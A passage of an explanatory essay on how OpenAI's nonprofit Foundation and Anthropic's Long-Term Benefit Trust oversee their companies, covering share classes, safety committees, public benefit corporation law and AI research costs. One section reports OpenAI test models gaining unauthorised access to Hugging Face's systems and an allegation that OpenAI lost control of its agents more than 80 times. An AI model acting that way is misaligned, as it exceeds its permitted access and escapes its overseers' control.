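The Foundation holds the company's Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a right to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its main assets, or create most other kinds of share that vote on directors. None of these powers depends on the Foundation's 26% stake, so it could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board, as Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*.

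Other shareholders can remove directors too. This takes a two-thirds shareholder vote, and no more than a third of the board can be removed in any twelve months, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from the campaign Not For Private Gain. If every share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against, about 90% of the other shares would have to back the removal. The Foundation could then fill the vacancy with somebody who shared the dismissed director's views.

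The board of a public benefit corporation normally decides how to weigh profit against the public benefit, as the Fletcher School at Tufts University notes. The restructuring agreements make an exception for safety and security issues, on which OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". If a safeguard would cost $5 billion in sales, the directors could not lawfully reject it because of the loss to shareholders.

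Much therefore depends on which decisions count as safety decisions. OpenAI has not publicly explained where it draws the line, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign's September review of OpenAI's compliance. If managers again had to choose between a flattering version of ChatGPT and one their staff thought healthier, they could call the choice a safety issue, which would make revenue irrelevant, or a product design issue, in which case shareholders' interests would count.

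The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all board meetings and receives the same information as the directors. OpenAI has not published the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority in full.

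Finally, the Foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or weaker Class N rights. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the change. He has no veto, but he could use the time to go to court. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court in 2002 when a charitable trust planned to sell its controlling stake in the chocolate maker Hershey. A judge blocked the sale, and the trust dropped the plan. The attorney general's main concern was the effect on the local community, which shows that an elected official may defend local jobs more eagerly than a charity's wider purpose. The first commitment in California's agreement with OpenAI is that the company will keep its headquarters in the state.

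### What the nonprofit gave up

The nonprofit's largest loss was the cap on profits, which had entitled it to everything above the cap. It now shares in the company's value from the first dollar, but other shareholders keep their part no matter how much the company is worth.

OpenAI has never published the total of its caps. Suppose it was $1 trillion, and ignore the Foundation's right to extra shares, its small earlier stake and any later dilution.

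| Total that OpenAI pays its owners | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

On these assumptions, the nonprofit does better under the new arrangement until the total reaches about $1.35 trillion, and worse after that. So the Foundation gains if OpenAI only becomes a very large company, but loses heavily if AGI creates the extraordinary wealth that the caps were meant to share. Whether the exchange was fair depends on how likely AGI is to create that wealth and on the value of the extra shares. Not For Private Gain said it would be pleased if the new stake matched the expected value of the old one, but OpenAI has not released the figures needed to check. The campaign also accepts that the new arrangement has the advantage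 of letting the Foundation start spending sooner.

The nonprofit also lost its claim to govern AGI. When OpenAI announced the start of the "AGI era" in September 2026, the Foundation kept its powers to choose directors and intervene on safety but gained no new authority over the technology.

The nonprofit's control over ordinary business also shrank. It used to manage the company, and the mission came before profit in every decision. The new company's directors may now weigh the mission against shareholders' interests in matters such as pricing, advertising and lobbying. The agreement with California ties OpenAI to the mission in its certificate of incorporation, and the Delaware Department of Justice still describes that mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI. Critics sometimes say OpenAI dropped safety from its mission, but their evidence is that the word "safely"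 disappeared from the summary in its tax filing.

### What the committee and the board have done

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model, that its requests for more information had held up others, and that nobody had resisted.

This is more than the nonprofit could show under the old structure, when its most important decision was reversed after five days. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why. The committee is older than the new company, so some of the delays may have come before the restructuring. The lack of resistance could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that it has asked only for delays they did not much mind. As far as outsiders know, the committee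 has not yet stopped a launch that the company badly wanted.

In August 2026, OpenAI decided that its Astra models might have reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. It paused a significant number of training and testing jobs until it could move them to more secure systems, and the company probably lost valuable time as a result. However, its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is safe to release, was supposed to specify the safeguards for such models before any reached that level. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025 and was working out the safeguards as it went along. The SSC is responsible for reviewing such processes, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee asked it to update the framework or to pause the jobs.

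The Foundation can appoint directors independently only to the extent that its own board is independent of the company. For most of the first year, Kolter was the only member of the Foundation's board who did not also sit on the company's. The agreements required a second such director by late October 2026, and on September 9 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* credits OpenAI only with meeting the minimum requirement.

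Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still serve on the company's board too. Removing the company's directors by majority vote would take six votes, so at least four people would have to vote against a board they sit on. The agreements require directors with both roles to attend annual training on their separate duties, but the company's chief compliance officer helps give it.

Many directors also have business connections with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain found such connections for six of the ten directors serving before Christiano arrived. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run the banks Nubank and BNY, which are OpenAI customers. The agreements require a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but let the company's board decide who qualifies.

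Having the same people on both boards has some advantages. They know the business, and managers have less reason to treat them as outsiders. A completely separate board might find it even harder to keep the staff's support than the directors who dismissed Altman did. But shared directors have divided loyalties, and an independent director with good information would be better. Kolter's right to attend the company's meetings suggests that a director can get that information without also sitting on the company's board.

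### A nonprofit with grant-makers and few visible overseers

The SSC's members are part-time directors, so they need staff to read test results, question researchers and follow up on problems. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone for this work. The Foundation had no chief executive and had made its first full-time hires only that March, mostly to run grant programmes and general operations. The New York Times later reported that the Foundation had hired more staff during 2026, but the account in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) mentions only the growth of its charitable work.

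Under the agreement with California, the company must give the Foundation the staff, technology and research access it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So if the committee has no staff of its own, the Foundation's directors are largely responsible. Staff on loan from the company would still depend on the company for their careers, which is a reason for the Foundation to hire some itself.

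At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. He answered that the company was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain criticised this answer for ignoring the nonprofit's duty to oversee the company. The answer proves less than his critics suggest, because the question was about research and a nonprofit can oversee safety work without doing it, but it does fit the pattern of hiring.

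The Foundation has grown very quickly as a grant-maker. It began 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year with reported assets of about $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. This made it the largest charity in the United States and, in principle, rich enough to endow a major laboratory. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that it approved about $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars in the eight months to December 2026.

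The OpenAI Foundation supports work on curing diseases and on what it calls AI resilience, meaning practical ways to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. Not For Private Gain approves of these aims and of several of the people hired to pursue them, but considers the spending slow for an organisation whose leaders expect AGI soon. American private foundations must generally spend about 5% of their assets each year, which would be around $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation. The rule does not apply to it, and a charity with few staff might waste a lot of money by trying to spend that much at once.

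This wealth also gives the Foundation a financial stake in OpenAI, which it oversees. If a delayed model cut OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.7 billion, roughly 40 times what it gave away in 2025. Not For Private Gain warns that the 15-year deadline on the Foundation's rights to further shares could also make the SSC favour speed. Legally, the committee may not consider shareholders' financial interests, including the Foundation's. But directors could easily persuade themselves that more money for medical research serves the mission.

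### What the July 2026 incident shows about oversight

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The SSC's best-known power, over model releases, was no help because OpenAI had not released these models, but its general authority to oversee model development did apply.

According to Not For Private Gain, staff connected suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that stopping them "was not required". OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own models were responsible for the July intrusion, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC heard about the earlier warnings. If it did not, it needs rules about what managers must report and staff who can find out what is happening inside the company. If the SSC did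 hear about them, its members let the tests continue, so better information would not have solved the problem.

OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge, and that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In November the company let in outside assessors (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Not For Private Gain agrees that models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but considers OpenAI's case the most serious.

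When Bonta approved the arrangement, his office said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that its concessions would ensure "safety will be prioritized". But on November 16, 2026, he sued both the company and the Foundation. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the incident on a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

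Bonta sued under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which he could also use against a developer with no nonprofit, so the lawsuit does not directly test the restructuring agreement. It does raise doubts about OpenAI's promise in that agreement to give his office "timely information about its operations" and make senior managers available every quarter. He now accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public documents and redacted messages. If he is right, he did not get the information when he most needed it, despite the promise.

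The public has even less information. The agreement requires the company to report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and the first report was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not released one by September, and there is no sign that it had by early December. Such a report could settle several open questions, including how often the SSC has intervened and how many people work for it.

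### Would the powers survive an IPO?

An IPO, which Altman has ruled out for 2026, would not by itself end the Foundation's control. Buyers of ordinary shares would get no right to appoint directors. The company generally could not create a rival class of voting shares or weaken the Class N shares without the Foundation's approval, and Bonta's office would get 21 days' notice before any weakening. However, the Foundation's board can choose to surrender the Class N shares, and nine of its eleven members also serve the company, which might favor a surrender.

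The SSC's right to approve safety decisions depends on a separate contract between the Foundation and the company. The company must send the attorney general any important amendment, but the public cannot read the contract. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the contract will remain in force after an IPO.

Issuing new shares would also make it easier for other shareholders to remove directors. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, which may already have reduced the Foundation's holding to about 22%. If it fell to 15%, a motion to dismiss directors would need support from 78% of the other shares instead of 90%. Selling its shares would reduce the Foundation's financial interest in rapid growth and give it money to spend, but would also remove its main defence against such a motion.

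Pressure on the board from employees and investors might matter more, as it did in 2023. Once the shares trade on a stock exchange, both groups would see within minutes how much money a halted release had cost them.

However, an IPO would force OpenAI to explain the nonprofit's control to buyers. Bracy and her co-author Orson Aguilar want the US securities regulator to pause the offering or set conditions until OpenAI discloses how that control could affect investors. Clear disclosure could help the Foundation, because people who bought shares knowing that a charity could halt any model would have weaker grounds to complain if it did.

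### Companies that foundations have owned for generations

Foundations have controlled large businesses in northern Europe for more than a century. The Carlsberg Foundation took over its founder's Danish brewery in the 1880s. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the drug maker Novo Nordisk but controls about 77% of the votes. American law discourages such arrangements by generally limiting private foundations to 20% of a company's voting stock.

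*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and colleagues, 2018) compared Danish companies owned by foundations with other Danish companies. Foundations kept their companies for longer than other owners did, and those companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and were more likely to survive. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that listed Danish companies controlled by foundations performed about as well as others.

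These results are evidence against a common objection to nonprofit control, that a company without profit-seeking owners must become inefficient. But they are only comparisons, and founders may be more likely to leave a business to a foundation if it is already stable and profitable. Some of the longer survival is also almost automatic, because a foundation that will not sell its company protects it from takeovers.

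These outcomes are an incomplete guide for AGI because they all concern the health of the business. A foundation can keep a company in business and profitable for a hundred years without stopping it from doing something harmful. A charitable foundation owns about 94% of the shares in Bosch, the German engineering group, while a separate trust holds nearly all the votes. Bosch still supplied parts for diesel cars whose software cheated emissions tests, and German prosecutors fined it €90 million for this in 2019.

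Even an independent foundation board may not restrain the company it owns. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2013) studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies between 2003 and 2008 and found that companies were more profitable when the foundation's board was more distant from the company's management. They argued that distant directors judged the company much as outside investors would. Separating OpenAI's boards further might therefore make its Foundation a more demanding owner, but the Foundation would also need a way to judge safety as clearly as it can judge profit from the company's accounts.

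In October 2025, the Novo Nordisk Foundation showed how much power a foundation can have over a company it controls. Novo Nordisk had been losing ground in the market for weight-loss drugs, and its chair and six other directors agreed to leave after the Foundation demanded faster change. The Foundation succeeded where OpenAI's board had failed in 2023, but it wanted better commercial results, as did investors and employees. OpenAI's Foundation would face much more resistance if it tried to hold back a profitable model.

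## Can a public benefit corporation resist its shareholders?

Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can lawfully give up profit to benefit the public, but its shareholders can still vote them out. OpenAI and Anthropic have each tried to solve this problem by letting someone other than outside investors choose the board. OpenAI relies on its nonprofit, and Anthropic relies on a trust and the company's seven founders.

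### What Delaware law lets directors do

Both companies are PBCs under Delaware law, which requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's stated public benefit. The law does not specify how much weight each should get. A director meets the balancing duty by making an informed decision in which they have no personal stake, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve of it.

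Few decisions would fail that test. A court would almost certainly uphold a board's decision to delay a model by six months for extra safety tests, even if the company lost $10 billion in sales. It would also uphold a board's decision to release the model on time after discussing the same risks. The law therefore allows a board to delay a release for safety but doesn't require it to. OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety questions, but that rule comes from the company's agreements with two attorneys general, and PBC law has no similar rule.

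Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports an example from Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley. Even if Twitter's directors had thought in 2022 that Elon Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would, in Gadinis's view, have breached their duty to shareholders, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. The directors of a PBC could have counted the likely effect on public debate as a reason to refuse.

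Gadinis simplifies a little, because an ordinary Delaware board may reject a bid if it honestly believes the company is worth more without the buyer. Twitter's directors would have struggled to argue this when their own advisers disagreed. But PBC status would only have allowed them to refuse Musk's bid, not required them to, and shareholders who wanted his money could have begun electing directors who would accept it.

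### Who can hold directors to the balance

Shareholders of a listed company can sue directors for failing to balance shareholders' interests with the public benefit only if the plaintiffs together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Zinner gives Anthropic's closing price on November 20 as $88.91, so about 22,500 shares would be enough. In an unlisted company, the plaintiffs must own 2% regardless of value, which meant about $10 billion in shares at OpenAI's October 2025 valuation.

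A campaign group with $2 million could therefore buy Anthropic shares and sue the board for taking too little care. It would probably lose, because the test protects hasty boards as well as cautious ones. Anthropic's trust apparently could not bring such a case, because its single share has no market value.

The people a public benefit corporation is meant to help cannot sue, because under the statute directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit. Anthropic's stated purpose is to benefit humanity, so if beneficiaries could sue, anyone could, and the company might be in court after every release. But the rule leaves enforcement to shareholders, who often lose money when a board becomes more cautious. No public official has the job of defending the beneficiaries, whereas state attorneys general do this for charities.

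Outsiders also get little information. A Delaware PBC must report to its shareholders every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but it need not publish the report or have anyone check it. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic, unlike a nonprofit, does not have to file annual public documents with the tax authorities. He also found that the company has changed the purpose stated in its charter, which in 2021 promised to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity".

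A company can give up PBC status. Delaware required a two-thirds shareholder vote for this until 2020. A simple majority is now enough unless the charter requires more, but the board must propose the change first.

Musk's company xAI was incorporated in Nevada as a benefit corporation under a similar law. It dropped that status in May 2024 without announcing it, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. Journalists learned of the change from state records more than a year later. A private company with a few dominant owners can evidently drop the status before the public has a chance to object.

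### Who elects Anthropic's board

Anthropic would find it harder to do the same, because its votes are divided among several groups. Anthropic describes five classes of share in its filing.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Founders, public investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
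| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The LTBT's trustees directly elect three of the seven directors, and another three are elected by general vote. According to Ortutay, the Trust also nominates the seventh, who could break a tie. But the Trust needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that director, and the founders will probably control the committee.

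The committee can refuse to remove a director only when the Trust has not accused the director of misconduct. If it refuses, Anthropic's employees decide by vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. This is presumably what Mowshowitz meant by saying that founders and employees together could overrule the Trust.

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, chairs the board and sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires this committee to be independent, but it exempts "controlled companies", as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains. Anthropic qualifies because the Trust elects most of its board. The Trust's power over the board has therefore allowed a founder to join the committee that can block the Trust.

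Buyers of the public Class A shares may vote on three directors and on general shareholder proposals, but the founders can always outvote them. Any four of the seven founders can decide how the Class F share votes. If no majority agrees, Lichtenberg reports, that share follows the split among the Class A votes, and ordinary shareholders decide the outcome only in that case. The Class F share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

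Ordinary shareholders would then control the general vote but not the board, because the Trust would still elect most of the directors. Directors would serve staggered three-year terms, so only about a third would come up for election each year. Many American companies once used staggered boards to discourage hostile takeovers.

The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. Anthropic says the Trust has expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In October 2026 its four members were a global health executive, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Trustees can hire or consult experts, but they might hesitate to overrule founders who know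 far more about the models.

### If they disagreed over a profitable model

Suppose Anthropic has a model ready to sell, and delaying it six months for more tests would cost $20 billion in revenue. If the founders want to wait and public investors do not, the founders should win easily. Investors cannot elect any director the founders oppose, and a lawsuit would have to show that no sensible person would have approved the delay. The investors could sell their shares, but that would not remove anyone from the board.

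Shareholders would still have some influence. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects Anthropic to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors to be patient while it burns billions of dollars. If it needs to sell more shares, investors can demand a lower price or refuse to buy.

Suppliers can apply pressure through contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A delayed model might cause Anthropic to miss such a target. But according to Zinner, only $10 billion of Google's promised financing was still to come after the IPO, so this threat has probably weakened.

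The outcome is much less certain if the Trust wants to wait and the founders do not. The trustees cannot order a delay. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing expressly denies them authority over daily management and strategy. They would first have to persuade the directors they had elected, who could then instruct the managers. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt a release itself.

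Managers might release the model before the directors voted. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, reports that Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, had not seen an explicit rule in the prospectus that sends such decisions to the board. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, believes the filing does show who can pause a release, and advises investors to find out whether that authority would survive a missed revenue target.

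If the board did vote, the Trust's three directors and the seventh director could impose the delay by four votes to three. If the seventh sided with the founders, the model would go on sale. The Trust could try to replace that director, but the nominating committee could refuse and put the question to the employees. A vote would also take time, and a dispute over a release may last only a few weeks.

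Anthropic's employees might support the Trust, since many presumably joined because of the company's safety promises. But nearly all of OpenAI's staff backed Sam Altman against the board in 2023. The employee vote could produce the same result without anyone threatening to resign.

A vacancy could also give the chief executive the deciding vote. In late October Anthropic had only six directors, three of whom the Trust had elected. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter in force before the IPO, found that the chief executive broke ties. If the board had split three to three under that rule, Dario Amodei would have decided whether to release the model. The Trust could reduce this risk by filling vacancies promptly, but this seat had been empty since May.

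Investors and founders together might be able to abolish the Trust. According to a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end it and remove its directors. Gioino (2026) described the paper in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, on the day the company filed confidentially for its IPO.

The founders' special share did not yet exist. If the same power survives and depends on the general vote, investors can no longer use it without the founders. If the threshold were 75%, the founders would have 50.1% and need about half the Class A votes. They might get them if the Trust were blocking a very profitable product.

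### Why Anthropic chose this structure

Anthropic's argument starts from its belief that AI may soon become extremely powerful. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the outside lawyers who helped design the Trust, traces the Trust's origins to this belief and the founders' commitment to social good. A board that investors elect might give too little weight to harms that fall on everyone else. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trustees as able to balance the public's interests with stockholders' because they gain nothing from the company's profits.

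Trustees without a financial stake might also know too little about AI, or make decisions that damage the company for no good reason. The founders' votes are partly a safeguard against this. In the filing, Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They know the technology, and they can resist an investor who wants to buy the company and change its policies.

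Fried defends the investors' power to end the Trust, a power that critics regard as the Trust's greatest weakness. He and Reiter compare Anthropic with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the independent directors refused to renew the licence of the firm that sold the ice cream in Israel. Seven American states withdrew almost $1 billion in pension money, and Unilever's market value fell by at least $20 billion over the following months.

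Unilever overrode the directors in 2022 and gave the Israeli firm a permanent right to sell the ice cream, so the directors had helped bring about the result they wanted to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice cream businesses. The boycott probably does not explain the whole fall in Unilever's value, since its shares also dropped in January 2022 after an unpopular bid for a consumer health business. But the case illustrates how directors who try to protect a company's mission can provoke a reaction they are too weak to resist.

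Fried concludes that Anthropic's trustees will be more careful because investors can dismiss them. That may work well if the trustees can compromise, for example by accepting a two-month delay instead of a six-month one. It would work badly if they were right that a model could cause a catastrophe, because investors would bear only a small part of the harm and could remove the trustees trying to prevent it.

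### What the critics object to

"The long-term benefit of humanity" is hard to measure. Anthropic could justify a delay as reducing risk, or a quick release as speeding up medical research. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told Ortutay that people in Silicon Valley may sincerely believe that whatever they are doing is good for humanity. People who believe this could honestly meet the balancing duty and still almost never choose to earn less.

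Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, asked Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Tallarita's earlier research gives some reason to doubt that one would last. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), which he wrote with Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, examined more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms. State laws allowed directors to consider employees and communities when negotiating these sales. The directors generally obtained good terms for shareholders, and often for executives and themselves, but very little for anyone else.

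Those directors worked for ordinary companies, whose shareholders could replace them. Anthropic has changed both what its directors may consider and who elects them, so the study is better evidence against relying on PBC status alone than against the Trust.

Critics have also complained for years about secrecy. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. According to loops, neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public in early October 2026. The charter gave shareholders no way to override the Trust, so any such power was presumably in the trust agreement. The voting agreement might have restricted which directors the Trust could appoint.

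Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal report, made a similar complaint on October 22, when Anthropic was already courting investors. Anthropic has since explained in its prospectus how it chooses trustees and directors, which answers part of the criticism. A listed company also faces questions from analysts and investors. Gadinis expects this to bring out much more information and thinks it could matter as much as the formal structure.

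The most serious objection is that Anthropic has moved power from investors to its founders and given the public very little. Citizens did not choose the founders and cannot remove them, though people who worry about shareholders may still welcome the change. The founders also helped choose the first trustees. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence, and he called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

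Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, argues that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". The company has some, including a safety and risk committee of its board, which in October consisted of two directors elected by the Trust. Anthropic could strengthen this arrangement considerably by requiring the committee's approval before releasing its most powerful models. Founders who wanted a quick release would then have to persuade directors whose seats they did not control.

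### Giving the profits away

Some proposals would leave the company in private hands but share what it earns. *The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI developers sign a binding promise to donate part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous compared with the world economy. A company might sign early because it would probably never have to pay, and the promise could please employees and governments. No frontier developer appears to have signed one, although OpenAI's former cap on investors' returns had a similar purpose.

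Suppose a clause required a company to give away none of its first $100 billion of annual profit, 1% of profit between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and 20% of profit between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. A company that earned $2 trillion would give away $209 billion, more than most governments spend in a year. It would still keep 80 cents of every extra dollar, so it would have good reason to earn more.

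Giving money away also does not make a company pay for harm to others. The trillion-dollar developer in the earlier example refused to spend $50 billion on tests because they would protect only $10 billion of its own value. If it donated half of all its profits, its owners would still refuse, because the tests would cost them $25 billion and protect only $5 billion of what they kept.

A clause with rising rates could discourage some gambles. Suppose a company is sure to earn $950 billion if it waits, but has an even chance of earning $2 trillion or nothing if it rushes ahead. Without a clause, rushing is worth $1 trillion on average, so the company rushes. Under the clause above, it would keep about $942 billion by waiting and an average of about $896 billion by rushing, so it would wait. The effect disappears if profits are too small to reach the higher rate, or if the owners care more about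 beating a rival than about money.

Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83. According to Bilanz, the fund may give money to nonprofits or support Anthropic's mission in other ways, so the company has a lot of freedom to decide what counts as a public benefit. The fund's Class N shares carry no general vote, so it may make the public richer without giving anyone outside Anthropic more say over the company's models.

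The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares is larger for them personally. By Lichtenberg's figures, each would give away about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion. They would then lose less from a delay, which should make it a little easier for them to accept one. Together they own roughly a tenth of the company and would own about 2% after their gifts, but they would lose no control because their special share would keep its votes. Rijo also reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares held by two charities.

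But a higher share price would benefit the founders and the causes they support. If the price rose by 10%, each founder would have about $400 million more to keep and $1.6 billion more to give away. At Anthropic's stock market debut, Dario Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Founders who believe this and expect their donations to save lives could feel a moral duty to keep the share price high.

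## Can AGI research be funded without selling AI?

A laboratory with nothing to sell would avoid some of a frontier developer's costs, because they come from having customers. It would still have to pay for computers, and the common objection to separating AGI research from commerce is that only customers and investors can afford them. In an interview quoted by R&D World, Daniela Amodei calls training models and running them for customers "a really big upfront cost", and OpenAI's early attempts to live on donations seem to support the objection.

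### What Anthropic spends

Anthropic's IPO filings give the clearest recent figures. The company took in $17.0 billion between July and September 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its operating expenses were $17.5 billion. The table combines this total with computing and staff figures from *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

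| Anthropic's operating expenses, July to September 2026 | Amount | Part of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure | $9.9 billion | 56% |
| Staff, including $1.1 billion paid in shares | $1.7 billion | 10% |
| Everything else, including $2.0 billion for matching employees' donations | $5.9 billion | 34% |

The computing figure covers both research and serving customers. Epoch AI's rough estimate for 2025, based on press reports, is that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research, including experiments and final training runs, and $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers. Staff and everything else made up the remaining $2.9 billion of its spending. Research therefore accounted for about 60% of computing spending.

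If that share still held in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $24 billion a year on research computing. The share has probably fallen, because revenue has grown so fast. If it was one third, the figure was about $13 billion. Adding the cost of the whole staff brings the total to roughly $20 billion to $31 billion a year, compared with about $70 billion for the entire company. A laboratory without customers might therefore do the same research for less than half of what Anthropic spends, but that is still far more than any charity has ever raised for AI.

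Anthropic's customers now cover most of its running costs. Sacra reports that its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, although that figure leaves out staff pay in shares. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had raised $141 billion from investors before its IPO, still had $131 billion of that, and raised about $117 billion more in the IPO. OpenAI has depended much more on investors. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that OpenAI's accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13 billion and costs of $34 billion. Investors made up the difference because they expected later sales to repay them.

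Anthropic needs so much capital to meet its purchase commitments and leases. These total $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that this total excludes another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in payments.

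Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* that about $448 billion of the commitments falls due before the end of 2030. That is around $105 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was running at $68 billion a year. The company acknowledges in the filing that its revenue must grow significantly for it to meet its obligations, and that many customers have no long-term contract.

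Much of this capacity is for customers, so these commitments are weak evidence that AGI research has to cost $895 billion. They are better evidence that Anthropic would find it hard to stop selling. If its directors held back a profitable model for a year, the company would still owe its suppliers about $70.7 billion in the twelve months from October 2026, by Zinner's account.

### Cheap training runs and expensive experiments

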